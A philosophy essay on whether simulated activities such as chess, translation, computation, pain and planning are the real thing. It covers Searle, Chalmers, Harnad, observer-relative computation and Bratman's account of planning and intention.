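The table applies these tests to eight activities. Most entries for the last four come from applying the tests, not from verdicts the tests' inventors gave.

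| Activity | Medium-independent? | Organizational invariant? | Essential feature a program might lack | Do the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | No | No | Falling water | Yes |
| Digestion | No | No | Breaking down food | Yes |
| Flight | No | No | Moving through the air | Yes |
| Addition | Yes | Yes | None, on the usual view | Yes |
| Chess | Yes | Choosing moves, yes; beating somebody, no | Perhaps accepting the rules | Partly |
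| Proving a theorem | Yes, for a formal derivation | Yes, for the derivation | Perhaps seeing why the theorem is true | Partly |
| Translating a sentence | The text, yes; its meaning, doubtful | Only the part inside the system | Perhaps knowing what the sentence means | No |
| Feeling pain | No clear answer | Yes, if the switch argument works | The feeling itself | No |

An activity can fail both tests and still be possible in several materials. Flight is an example. An airplane flies although it has no feathers and doesn't flap, but a computer program with nothing else attached can't fly.

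The tests give different answers about chess because medium independence is a property of the game, whereas causal topology is a property of a particular system. If someone moved Ben's opponent to an empty desert and fed it random input, it might keep its internal organization but would no longer be playing him. Preserving the game requires including Ben and the server in the system. Chalmers makes the same exception for knowledge, and it doesn't undermine the claim that the moves are real when an opponent is there.

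A formal proof is much like a game. Haugeland treats algebra as a game in which the player starts with some formulas and adds new ones according to the rules. Whether a derivation is correct doesn't depend on who or what writes it. But people also speak of proving something to somebody. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem in 1976, some mathematicians were uneasy because nobody could check all the cases by hand. They wanted a proof to give them understanding as well, and weren't worried that the computer had only simulated checking the cases.

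Translation is a harder case than chess because words are about things. To translate the English word "bank" into French, a translator has to know whether it means a place that holds money or the side of a river, and the spelling doesn't show which. A program may still choose the right word and produce a usable French sentence. If that is all "translating" means, the program translates. But anyone who thinks a translator must understand the sentence will have to decide whether the program understands anything before answering.

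Medium independence gives little guidance on whether pain survives being simulated, since pain doesn't obviously consist of moves between definite positions. The switch argument clearly implies that it does, while people who think pain depends on living tissue firmly disagree. Observing the machine's behavior wouldn't settle the dispute, because the switch argument assumes that the behavior stays the same.

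### Harnad and the squiggles

The psychologist Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's 1980 paper. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), Harnad recalls that he found the paper tedious at first and meant to refute it, until he realized he agreed with its main point. He thinks Searle's real target is the claim that mental states are computational states, and so don't depend on which physical system runs the program. For Harnad, the man in the Chinese room refutes this claim, because he runs the same program as the computer but doesn't understand Chinese.

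On this reading, chess is easy to simulate because the medium doesn't matter, so bottle tops work as well as ivory pieces. That is harmless for chess but a problem for strong AI. If the medium makes no difference to understanding either, defenders of strong AI can't answer Searle by saying that a computer is the right sort of thing to run the program and a man in a room is the wrong sort.

Defenders of the chess reply can turn to the systems reply and argue that the room contains a second mind, as Chalmers does. If a demon did the work of all the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, he argues, the experiences would belong to the system the demon keeps running. The demon would no more share them than it would share the experiences of an ant that crawled into its skull. Harnad objects that such replies could rescue any theory. That seems too harsh, since Chalmers has a separate argument that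 organization is enough for experience, and the second mind follows from it. Without that argument, though, the second mind would be hard to believe in.

Harnad's own objection concerns what the symbols are about. In *Against Computational Hermeneutics*, Harnad (1990) complains about people who say that a chess program makes a move because it thinks it should get its queen out early. He wants to separate what really is thinking from what people can merely interpret as thinking. He proposes replacing the meaningful labels in a description of a program with nonsense, following Searle's "squiggle-squiggle", so that a symbol labeled "bird" becomes "squiggle". The program runs as before, because it uses only the shapes of its symbols, but the reader is less tempted to suppose that it is thinking about birds.

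Harnad (1994), in *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation; Cognition Isn't*, admits that interpretations of programs aren't as arbitrary as horoscopes, because it is hard to devise a set of symbols and rules that makes sense throughout, as arithmetic does. But he argues that the sense comes from the people who interpret the symbols, whereas a person's thought that the cat is on the mat is about the cat without anyone having to interpret it. He calls this the symbol grounding problem.

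The objection does not apply to the emulated calculator. In the same paper, Harnad defines computing as manipulating symbols whose shapes are unrelated to their meanings. He imagines a machine that can handle 2 + 2 only while it is connected to two pairs of things, and he doubts that it is computing the sum, as opposed to being an instance of it. The laptop needs no such pairs. It manipulates the digits by their shapes, so it computes in his sense, and so does the calculator it emulates. He can also accept that the chess program really makes moves, since he objects only to people attributing thoughts to it.

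In the case of thinking, Harnad suspects that symbols get their meaning from a robot's ability to pick out and deal with the things they stand for. Sensing and moving, like heating, aren't symbol handling. A man who handled the robot's symbols would be doing only part of what the robot does, so his failure to understand would prove nothing about whether the robot understands. Searle disagrees, as his reply about the man inside a robot shows. On Harnad's view, a text-only translation program and a robot that can fetch the cat might belong in different rows of the table, even if they produced the same French.

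Grounding may not be enough either, and Harnad doesn't claim it is. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), he says that even if a robot did everything a person can do for a lifetime, only the robot would know whether it felt anything.

### Planets, hearts and the switch

In that paper, Harnad also argues against organizational invariance. A computer can model the solar system's gravity to any precision, but nothing in the computer orbits anything. A simulated heart, unlike an artificial one, pumps no blood. He thinks people notice the difference between the simulation and the real thing in these cases because motion is visible, but miss it with thinking because only the thinker can observe thinking.

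This may explain why people are drawn to machine minds, but it doesn't count against Chalmers, who has already agreed that motion and pumping aren't organizational invariants. Harnad also says that the computer has the wrong causal structure, that of hardware running a program rather than planets attracting one another. But Chalmers requires only the same pattern of dependence, not the same forces, and a computer can have that pattern while differing from the planets in everything else.

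Harnad's objection to the switch argument is better. He says that the argument's conclusion only restates what its premises assume. If the two circuits must produce the same behavior, the person will go on reporting the same thing even if the switch turns off all her feeling. To infer from her reports that her feeling hasn't changed, one has to assume that feeling can't change unless the causal pattern does, which is very close to the conclusion.

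Chalmers can answer that the alternative is hard to accept, because someone whose toothache vanished at the flick of a switch would go on groaning, asking for the dentist and sincerely insisting that it hurt. Harnad doesn't say that he believes in such people, only that an argument can't rule them out by assuming they would behave like everyone else. The switch argument is therefore best read as showing what people must accept if they deny that experience is an organizational invariant. It doesn't prove them wrong, and those who already think that the material matters may be willing to accept this consequence.

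### The case for putting minds with digestion

Searle thinks the mind's physical makeup matters, since he compares the mind with lactation and photosynthesis. Harnad uses the word "neuralism" for the idea that some of the brain's physical properties, such as its chemistry, are essential to thinking. He doesn't rely on this idea himself, and says only that thinking may need some physical property that computation leaves out. A machine without neurons might also have that property.

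In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 article in the same journal that published Searle, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A program is separate from the hardware that runs it, but Seth sees no such clean division in a brain. Its cells continually maintain themselves as they send signals, and its work includes keeping the body alive. If what a brain does can't be separated from what it is, it may have no program for a computer to copy.

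This challenges the second step of the switch argument, in which a chip does everything that a neuron does. A neuron uses energy, gets rid of waste and responds to chemicals around it. A chip that only copied its signals might leave out something that matters. Chalmers could reply that if these processes affect behavior, they belong in the causal topology, and the engineers should copy them as well. Seth's supporters can answer that copying the pattern of metabolism doesn't produce metabolism, just as copying the pattern of digestion doesn't produce digestion. Both replies are consistent, but they differ over whether metabolism matters to experience because of its effects or because of what it is.

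The evidence for the biological view is suggestive at most. Every known conscious being is alive, but every one also evolved on Earth, and hardly anyone thinks consciousness requires that. Seth's argument is also narrower than Searle's. It concerns consciousness, which Seth distinguishes from intelligence, so someone could accept it about pain and still think that a machine without experience proves theorems or plays chess well. Searle needs the comparison with digestion to hold for understanding too.

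### Calling understanding informational

People who group understanding with arithmetic often say that understanding is an informational kind, meaning that it depends on how a system transforms information and not on what the system is made of. Addition plausibly fits this description, and rain obviously doesn't. But calling understanding an informational kind isn't evidence that it belongs with addition.

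Whether an adding machine is made of gears, relays or silicon, we can use arithmetic to check that its results are sums. To establish that a machine understands Chinese, we would need to know whether transforming information as a Chinese speaker does is enough for understanding. Searle offers the Chinese room as a case in which the information is transformed correctly without any understanding. The reply that the machine must understand because understanding is informational assumes that his example fails.

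After Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote that denying it really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. This comparison can hide an assumption about what counts as thinking. Everyone can see that an airplane stays up, but applying the comparison to Deep Blue requires first saying what the equivalent of staying up is for thinking. If it is finding good moves, Deep Blue thinks, but if it is being aware of a position, the comparison doesn't help settle the question.

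Some of the disagreement is about words. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note in their AI textbook that English speakers say airplanes fly but don't say submarines swim, and arguing over that usage wouldn't teach us anything about submarines. Whether a program "translates" may also be partly a question of usage, but whether something is in pain is not, because changing the meaning of "pain" wouldn't make anything hurt less.

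"Understanding" can mean a set of abilities, or it can mean something that also requires conscious experience. If understanding a story means being able to answer questions about it, draw the right conclusions and connect it with other things one knows, then it is a psychological property in Chalmers's sense, and any system with the right organization has it. Harnad insists that understanding a language means consciously understanding it. In that sense, these abilities alone don't establish that a machine understands, and a defender of machine understanding has to show that the right organization also gives rise to conscious experience.

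## Whether a machine computes only relative to its users

The chess reply relies on the pocket calculator, which seems to be a clear case of a machine really doing something that people also do. From 1990 on, Searle attacked this example too. He argued that a machine adds, or computes anything else, only if somebody interprets its physical states as numbers or symbols. In his terms, machine arithmetic is observer-relative, meaning that, like money, it exists only because conscious beings treat something in a certain way.

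The claim that a machine computes only relative to its users applies to real calculators too, so it doesn't rescue the principle that a simulation is never the real thing. But it does give Searle another argument against strong AI. He would still be conscious if everyone else took him for a statue, so having a mind doesn't depend on observers. If computing does depend on them, it can't be what gives anything a mind, and grouping understanding with arithmetic doesn't help the case for strong AI.

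### Searle's argument from syntax

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, starts from Alan Turing's description of computing. A Turing machine follows a list of instructions to write and erase 0s and 1s on a tape and to move the tape one square at a time. But a home computer contains only things like voltages that engineers treat as digits, and it has no tape. Ned Block had pointed out that 4 volts and 7 volts could serve as the two digits, and that the gates could even be worked by cats, mice and cheese.

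Searle thinks it is a mistake to compare computers to carburetors, as most people do when they conclude that computers can be made of many materials. In his view, a carburetor has to produce a certain physical effect, which rules out some materials, whereas a computer needs only states that somebody can label as 0s and 1s.

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to rules.
2. Nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. Somebody has to treat it as one.
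3. So nothing computes because of its physics alone.
4. So nobody could discover that a brain computes in the way that people discovered that hearts pump blood.

Searle sums up the second step as "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", and adds that he should have seen this ten years earlier. In the Chinese room argument, he assumed that a computer manipulates symbols and denied only that it understands them. In the new argument, he claims that even the symbols are symbols only for the people who use the machine.

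In his 1999 review for The New York Review of Books, Searle applied the point to 2 + 2 = 4, saying that a machine built to do the sum "is just an electronic circuit with very rapid changes" in things like voltage levels. He also contrasted two technologies that Kurzweil had discussed together. A brain implant relieves Parkinson's disease whatever anyone thinks about it, but when researchers use strands of DNA to work out a salesman's best route, the strands stand for cities only because the researchers say so.

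### WordStar on the wall

Searle's most famous illustration is the wall behind him. He says some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as WordStar, a popular word processor of the time. Under some description, then, the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program.

Searle doesn't explain how to find the pattern, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a method in 1988. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains it and tries to refute it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. It is always changing slightly, so it never has exactly the same total state twice. Call its states in the seven minutes s1 to s7. To show that the rock is running a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, let "A" mean "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and let "B" mean "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as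 the machine would. A different grouping would match a different machine.

Chalmers's objection is that a machine's rules also cover what didn't happen, not that the groupings are strange. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that has no label. And if the machine has a further rule that C leads to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to it, because C never occurred.

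Chalmers then shows that a modest addition would meet this complaint. If the rock contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it, then its physical states can be grouped so that it satisfies all the rules of any machine that has no input and no separate parts. He concludes that such machines are too simple to tell us anything about minds. Allowing input helps but does not solve the problem. If a device that always outputs 0 also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs, it would count as running a program that laboriously tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

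This is why Chalmers requires a separate physical part for each part of the computation, as in his test for a shared causal topology. A device could still meet this requirement trivially if every part recorded the states of all the others. But such a device with three parts would triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his conditions don't exclude such a device in principle, but they do exclude the wall. If a user types "car" instead of "cat", WordStar shows a different word, while the wall's molecules go on moving much as before.

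*Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz 1998) summarizes a 1996 paper in which Jack Copeland criticized the labels themselves. To label the wall, someone has to run WordStar on a real computer, record its contents at every step, and match the record to successive states of the wall. Copeland objects that all the computing took place in the other machine, that the labels work only for the period of the recording, and that they don't show what the wall would have done in other circumstances. He accepts only "honest" interpretations, which are not made up after the event and are also true of what the machine would have done in those circumstances.

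Scheutz replies that a cleverer labeling can satisfy both conditions and still make almost any object run a simple automaton. He concludes that nobody had yet given an adequate account of what it takes to run a program, not that Searle was right. He also thinks Chalmers missed the main point of Putnam's argument, but doesn't defend this claim in the paper.

The computer scientist John Mark Bishop, whose use of the storm prompted the 2009 blog post about begging the question, argued against appealing to what a machine would have done in other circumstances. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), he gives up the claim that everything runs every program and defends a weaker one, that over a limited time everything goes through the same series of states as a given program does on a particular run. This may be enough to cause trouble about experience, because it is odd that a machine's pain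 at noon could depend on what an idle part of it would have done if something else had happened. Chalmers mentions that the philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised a similar puzzle, but leaves it for another occasion.

Bishop's objection is much weaker for arithmetic. A toy that shows 42 whichever keys a child presses isn't adding, even when the child happens to press 27 + 15. Whether a device adds depends on what it would have shown for other numbers, and Chalmers and Copeland say the wall lacks the right responses to other inputs.

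Searle expected this kind of answer. He says in the address that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring causal relations among the program's states. But he thinks this doesn't help, because a state still counts as a symbol only for somebody. The wall isn't a premise of his argument, so refuting that example doesn't refute the second step. Searle allows that scientists might find a pattern in his brain that matches a text editor, just as they might find a rock shaped like a chair. But he says the rock wouldn't be functioning as a chair unless somebody regarded it or used it as one.

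### One circuit, two functions

A circuit supports the second step better than the wall does. The circuit has two input wires and one output wire, each carrying either a high or a low voltage, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers may let high stand for 1 and low for 0, or the reverse.

| Inputs and output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|
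| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the middle column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes AND. In the right-hand column, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same circuit computes OR.

The answer to the wall example can't settle whether the circuit computes AND or OR, because the circuit meets the causal conditions for both equally well. Both labelings are correct for all four combinations of inputs, including those that never occur, and nobody has to make up either one after the event.

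But the table doesn't show that people can read the circuit however they like. Even if they label each of the three wires separately, they have only eight labelings, which yield eight of the sixteen possible functions of two binary digits. None of the eight is exclusive OR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. So no labeling makes this circuit compute the last digit of the sum of two binary digits.

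The same thing happens with Searle's example of 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose a circuit adds four-digit binary numbers and drops any carry beyond the fourth digit. With the usual labels, it turns 0010 and 0010 (2 and 2) into 0100 (4). With the labels reversed, the same voltages turn 1101 and 1101 (13 and 13) into 1011 (11). The circuit still follows a rule under the reversed labels. It always adds the two numbers plus 1, and subtracts 16 if the total is too big for four digits, so 13 and 13 give 27 − 16 = 11. The voltages are therefore compatible with two rules of arithmetic, but the circuit doesn't multiply under either reading.

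Searle considers the view that a computer doesn't really multiply 6 by 8 but does really handle 0s and 1s, and that these small steps add up to multiplication. He replies that the 0s and 1s are labels just as much as the 6 and the 8 are, and the table supports him. But a critic can point out that, one level further down, the output is high only when both inputs are high, whatever labels anyone uses. Chalmers would call a complicated pattern of this kind a computation, whereas Searle says it becomes one only when somebody interprets it. Their disagreement is partly about what to call the pattern.

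Copeland had argued against Searle's claim about the wall, but he accepts the relabeling puzzle. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021), Fresco, Copeland and Wolf say that a physical system's behavior doesn't determine which function it computes, except in special cases. The observation goes back at least to the engineer Ralph Slutz in the 1950s. It may also apply to much larger systems. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to run two different complex automata at once. If running the right automaton were enough for a mind, such a system might have two minds.

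Chalmers accepts that a powerful computer running two AI programs might have two minds. He also grants that computation is observer-relative in a weak sense, since people can choose which of several true descriptions of a machine to use, though they can't choose whether a description is true. This seems right about the circuit, which computes AND under one labeling and OR under the other, regardless of who observes it. The weak sense is not enough for Searle, who needs the stronger claim that nothing computes at all without an interpreter.

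### Mechanisms that need no interpreter

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini tries to define computing without referring to interpreters or meanings. Pigliucci (2013) reports that Piccinini distinguishes two reasons for thinking that everything computes. One is that computing depends on how one chooses to describe a thing, and the other is that any causal process is a computation. Piccinini accepts neither, and in *Physical Computation* (2015) he defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to transform certain physical states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states.

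In a calculator, the states are voltages that the circuits reliably keep distinct. The voltages don't have to stand for anything. The same rule could operate on the positions of cogs, as long as the other parts responded differently to each position. A stomach has a function, but that function is digesting food, which depends on the food's chemistry. A wall may hold up a roof, but its function isn't to transform states according to such a rule.

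On this account, a broken calculator can make mistakes, because it fails to do what it is for. But its function seems to depend on people, since Piccinini explains functions as regular contributions to the goals of living things, and the goals here belong to people who want sums done. They have to have a use for the calculator, though nobody has to interpret its states. Searle held in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) that functions are observer-relative, so he would probably not regard this as a refutation. The account still partly answers his example of the wall, because a heart's contribution to an animal's survival doesn't depend on what anybody thinks about hearts.

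A circuit's function doesn't obviously settle whether it computes AND or OR either. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, note that a conventional AND gate can be used just as well to compute OR. Some philosophers say that the circuit's function is to give a high output for two high inputs, and that nothing more needs settling. Others look for an answer in what the states mean or in the device's surroundings. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, appeal where necessary to what the device does for things further away from it.

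The same circuit can produce different behavior in different surroundings. Suppose an engineer connects it to two touch sensors and a robot arm. If the sensors send a high voltage when touched and the arm moves when the output is high, the arm moves only when something touches both sensors. If the sensors instead send a low voltage when touched and the arm moves when the output is low, the arm moves when something touches either one. The philosopher Frances Egan discusses a similar example of Shagrir's in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*. Shagrir uses it to argue that what a system's states represent sometimes determines which computation it performs. Egan, who regards such content as only a gloss on what the system does, resists that conclusion.

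No one needs to interpret either robot for its arm to move when it does. A desk calculator acts on the world mostly through the people who read its screen, so Searle's conclusion is more plausible for it than for a machine that acts directly. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, takes a position between Searle and his critics. He holds that such devices literally compute, but only because some person has assigned labels to their internal states. On this view, a calculator could go on adding in an empty office because someone had already assigned the labels.

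Stevan Harnad, who accepts the Chinese room argument, thinks Searle went too far in 1990. In *Re: Searle: Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2001), a reply to a student, Harnad says that only the meaning of a code needs an interpreter. The genetic code was a code before biologists deciphered it. A recipe for Boston cream pie would still be a recipe if it grew on a tree, since very few things can be read consistently as one.

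The genetic code is a better example than the recipe, because cells build proteins from it without anyone reading it. The recipe depends on a language, and in another language the same marks might be instructions for something else. Harnad is right that most objects can't be read as a recipe for anything, but this shows only that a recipe has few possible readings, as the circuit does, not that it has just one.

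### Chess and reverse chess

Deep Junior was a strong chess program of the early 2000s. In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) says that its states represent chess positions only because people interpret them that way, and that people could have interpreted them very differently. He agrees with Searle that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective, but he doesn't think this means there is nothing to discover about how a brain computes.

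A version of the AND/OR puzzle arises for the program that beat Ben. Reverse chess is an imaginary game with the same board, pieces and legal moves as chess, but the checkmated player wins. We can also interpret the program as a very bad player of reverse chess. It keeps steering toward positions in which it loses, and its search assumes that Ben is trying to lose too. This interpretation requires no change to the program, and it fits every move the program made and every move it would have made if Ben had replied differently.

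Much is still fixed, however users interpret the program. It picks moves that lead toward one set of final positions and away from another, and it adjusts when Ben gets in the way, so it would be false to say that it moves at random. Searle said that the symbols in Deep Blue could just as well stand for dance steps. They could, but only if the dance had 64 places, dancers who may move only in certain ways, and a rule for when to stop that matches checkmate. Few dances meet those conditions, and a wall doesn't have this kind of structure either, since it does nothing different when Ben moves a different pawn.

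The server's rules and the understanding between its users, not the program alone, determine that those final positions are wins and that the program is playing chess rather than reverse chess. To this extent Searle is right that the game depends on observers, but Ben's game depends on them too. If he wandered into a club that played only reverse chess, his checkmates would lose him the game. The difference is that Ben would have meant to win at chess, and on Searle's view he would have meant it whether or not anyone interpreted him that way.

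## Whether planning is more like a storm or more like arithmetic

Ben, who lost a game to a chess program, may have planned an attack on its king several moves before he started it. The program attacked his king too, and we can ask whether it had planned to. Planning is harder to classify than rain or addition because the word covers at least three things.

A plan can be a sequence of steps that would reach a goal if somebody took them, like a route or a recipe. Planning can also be a process in which someone models what would happen under various options, compares the results, and chooses based on the comparison. And a person who plans to do something has usually settled on doing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this settling involves a special kind of commitment.

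A footnote in Metapsychology's *Faces of Intention*, a review of one of Bratman's later books, shows how easily the steps of a plan can exist without a commitment to act, and vice versa. A government may have detailed plans for total war against Albania that nobody intends to carry out. Someone else may plan to go to Rome without yet having any idea how to get there.

### The route to Paris

Conscious Entities, the blog that discussed Bishop's use of the storm, also has a post about an article by Mark O'Brien, who defends the view that thought is computation. O'Brien accepts that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet, but he thinks simulation works better for abstract things. The blogger agrees and gives the example of a simulated flight to Paris. The flight takes nobody anywhere, but the route the program calculates is the one a traveler would really use, so it makes no sense to call the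 route simulated.

Suppose the program simulates a trip from Edinburgh to Paris with a change of planes. Changing in Amsterdam leaves 35 minutes between flights, and changing in Brussels leaves 80. The simulated traveler needs 50 minutes to cross an airport, so the program routes him through Brussels. A real traveler can copy down this route and use it to get to Paris, even though the program only simulated the trip.

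Unlike a sum, a route depends on a timetable. If the timetable is out of date and the Brussels flight no longer exists, the program has failed to find a route, much as a faulty calculator that shows 32 for 27 + 15 has failed to find the sum.

Searle can accept all this. He remarked in The New York Review of Books, about DNA strands that stood for a salesman's cities, that "the DNA knows nothing about cities". He could also say that the program knows nothing about Brussels. The traveler knows what "Brussels" refers to, and that may be enough to make the steps a route to Paris.

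We also can't tell much from a good route about how it was produced. A leaflet can contain one without having planned it, and someone who drew the names of airports from a hat might get one by luck, without planning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design for an artificial agent that separates containing a plan from having adopted one. The agent has a library of "plans-as-recipes", which are ways of doing things that it knows about, and a separate store of the plans it has adopted.

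The blogger is more cautious about applying the Paris example to minds. A simulation reproduces the features that matter for some purpose and leaves out the others. The traveler's physical location matters to being in Paris but not to the route. Nobody knows which features matter to consciousness, so he thinks it begs the question to assume that a computer can reproduce them. O'Brien replied in the comments that he was claiming only that consciousness might be like the route. The features that matter to planning are easier to identify, at least when planning means looking ahead.

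### Looking ahead in the game tree

Arakawa (2020), in *Planning with Brain-inspired AI*, defines planning as producing a sequence of actions that fits the present situation and the goal before acting, instead of by trial and error. The planner has to represent the situation, the goal, the available actions and their results, evaluate those results, and search through the possibilities. Arakawa says imagining the results can be regarded as mental simulation.

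The small game tree in which White chooses between moves A and B has all of these parts. The model is the set of rules that generate each new position, plus the assumption that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The goal is a high score for White. The program compares A's value of −2 with B's value of 0 and selects B.

The program also selects B because of the comparison. If Black's best reply to A led to +2 instead of −2, A would be worth min(+3, +2) = +2, and the program would play A. A program that printed B in every position would make the same move here without planning it.

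Arakawa excludes some activities that look like planning. Psychologists often test planning with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. Arakawa doesn't consider it a proper planning task, because a player can solve it without searching. For the same reason, a chess program that plays its first ten moves from a stored list of openings isn't planning them. It starts to plan, in this sense, when the list runs out and it has to search.

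*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. It draws on reinforcement learning, a theory of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people make a choice that affects which choices they get next.

Suppose the left lever opens a red box seven times out of ten and a blue box otherwise, while the right lever does the reverse. A woman pulls the left lever, gets the blue box by chance, and finds money in it. If she repeats whatever paid last time, she will pull the left lever again, but if she uses a model of how the levers work, she will pull the right one, because it opens the blue box more often. According to the abstract, choices that are sensitive to such probabilities are evidence that people plan by simulating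 outcomes.

This account makes Searle's storm a poor comparison for looking ahead. If a weather service replaces an old computer with a laptop that emulates it, the laptop produces the same forecasts, and nobody would call them simulated forecasts. No rain falls inside either machine, because both only model rain. If planning also consists of modeling outcomes, a program that faithfully simulates Ben's planning has to model the same outcomes he does and compare them as he does. It is then hard to see what part of looking ahead the program leaves out.

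The argument requires a faithful simulation, because a program that looked up Ben's moves in a list would simulate his play without comparing anything. Searle would also say that the old computer's numbers were about the weather only for the meteorologists who read them. But the chess program uses its own numbers, the −2 and the 0, to choose and send move B, whether or not anyone reads them.

The Conscious Entities blogger also worries that computer simulations may not preserve causes. In a brain, he says, event A causes event B. In a computer, the program may produce a symbol for A and then a symbol for B, without the first causing the second. If that were true of the game tree, the comparison wouldn't really cause the choice.

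O'Brien replies that raising the first flag is part of the physical process that raises the second. He seems right about a live search, since changing the stored score changes the move. But the blogger's worry applies to a recording, because a program that replayed the figures from yesterday's search and then displayed B would still display B if somebody altered one of the scores.

### Kasparov's strategy and the man in the room

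Searle listed "planning overall strategy" among the things Kasparov did and Deep Blue didn't. A strategy in this sense is more than a good line of play. A player who decides to attack on the king's side may spend an hour considering every move in light of that decision.

One can adapt Searle's Chess Room to planning by having the rulebook lead the man through a game-tree search on paper. By move 20, White's pieces surround the black king, and the opponent outside says White has obviously been planning this attack since move 12. The man has planned no attack. He doesn't know there is a king, and if asked what he was trying to do, he would say he was following the book.

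The opponent may still be right about the room as a whole, depending on what he means. At move 12, the man's papers may have contained a line of play that led to the attack, so the attack was there as a sequence of steps. His calculations also compared that line with others. But if the book told him to throw the papers away after each move and start again, nothing in the room carried a plan to attack from one move to the next. He made the best-scoring move nine times in a row, and together those moves formed an attack.

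Searle is therefore right that such a machine lacks part of what Kasparov had. The machine may lack a strategy because its symbols mean nothing to it, as Searle argues, but it may also lack one because it keeps no decision from one move to the next. A programmer could make it keep its decisions without giving its symbols any meaning.

Searle could respond that Deep Blue plans only in a loose sense. In the same review, he says that a chess machine has no intelligence in what he calls the psychological sense, but that it is "perfectly legitimate" to call it more intelligent than Kasparov in an observer-relative sense, because it gets better results. If planning is the same, Deep Blue plans in the sense that people built it to do work they would otherwise have to plan themselves.

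A clerk who compares the totals of forty columns without knowing that each column is a route plausibly isn't planning a trip. The firm plans it, and the clerk only helps. But calling the program's planning observer-relative suggests that it depends on how people regard the machine, when the comparison that leads to move B happens regardless. Searle's better argument is that comparing numbers isn't planning unless the planner knows what the numbers are about.

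### Bratman's trip home

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people settle things in advance instead of deciding when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, so people can't do all of it at the moment of action. They also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities.

His example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which means he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would do, but he doesn't consider it because he plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus, and he weighs speed against cost. If he settles on a taxi at six o'clock, then at six he will normally try to take one. Meanwhile, he doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go home on Sunday.

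Bratman's commitment therefore guides what he does when the time comes, leads him to look for means, and rules out conflicting options. It also has "a characteristic stability or inertia" (Bratman, quoted in Makowski 2016, *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*), because an intention resists reconsideration. Bratman regards this resistance as a defining feature of intention. By contrast, a person can want to go home and still wonder all week whether to do it.

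The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what it seems best to do, given what one knows at present. Bratman thinks this makes intentions too weak. Suppose a man has decided to go to the theater instead of a piano concert, and finds on arriving that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might choose the concert, but reconsidering takes time and could upset other arrangements, such as meeting friends afterward. It can be reasonable for him to buy the ticket without reconsidering, even if doing so would have changed his mind.

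*Plans, Planning, and Intention* challenges Bratman's account of planning. As the abstract presents that account, people first settle on an end, which stops their deliberation, and then plan the means. If planning is simulation, people evaluate ends and means together, since a simulated outcome includes the actions that lead to it. A person deciding whether to have a drink may already take into account how to reach for the glass.

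This is a good objection to the view that ends always come first, but a weaker one to commitment, because simulating outcomes takes time too. Someone who has run through the options for Sunday and picked the taxi could run through them again at four o'clock, and again at half past. At some point she has to stop and act on the result, and intention, in Bratman's sense, explains how people do this.

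### A machine that sticks to its plan

If commitment is the role Bratman describes, engineers can try to build something that fills it. Bratman and two computer scientists described such a design in 1988. One part of the agent looks for ways to carry out the plans it has adopted. A filter then discards options that are incompatible with those plans, so the agent doesn't spend time weighing them. An override lets an incompatible option through if it meets certain conditions, such as offering an unusually good opportunity.

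Programmers could add a filter of this kind to a chess program. Once the program has adopted a plan to attack on the king's side, it considers only the moves that fit the plan, perhaps eight out of thirty. Looking two moves ahead for each side then means examining 8 × 30 × 8 × 30 = 57,600 lines of play instead of 810,000. The override might admit any move that wins a piece, even if it doesn't fit the attack.

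This program will sometimes miss a slightly better move because the move didn't fit its plan, just as the man at the theater may miss a slightly better evening, but it can use the time it saves to search deeper. Its decision on move 12 now affects what it considers on move 15, which wasn't true of the program that started again every time. If Ben asks whether it has been planning its attack since move 12, something in the machine's history would make the answer yes.

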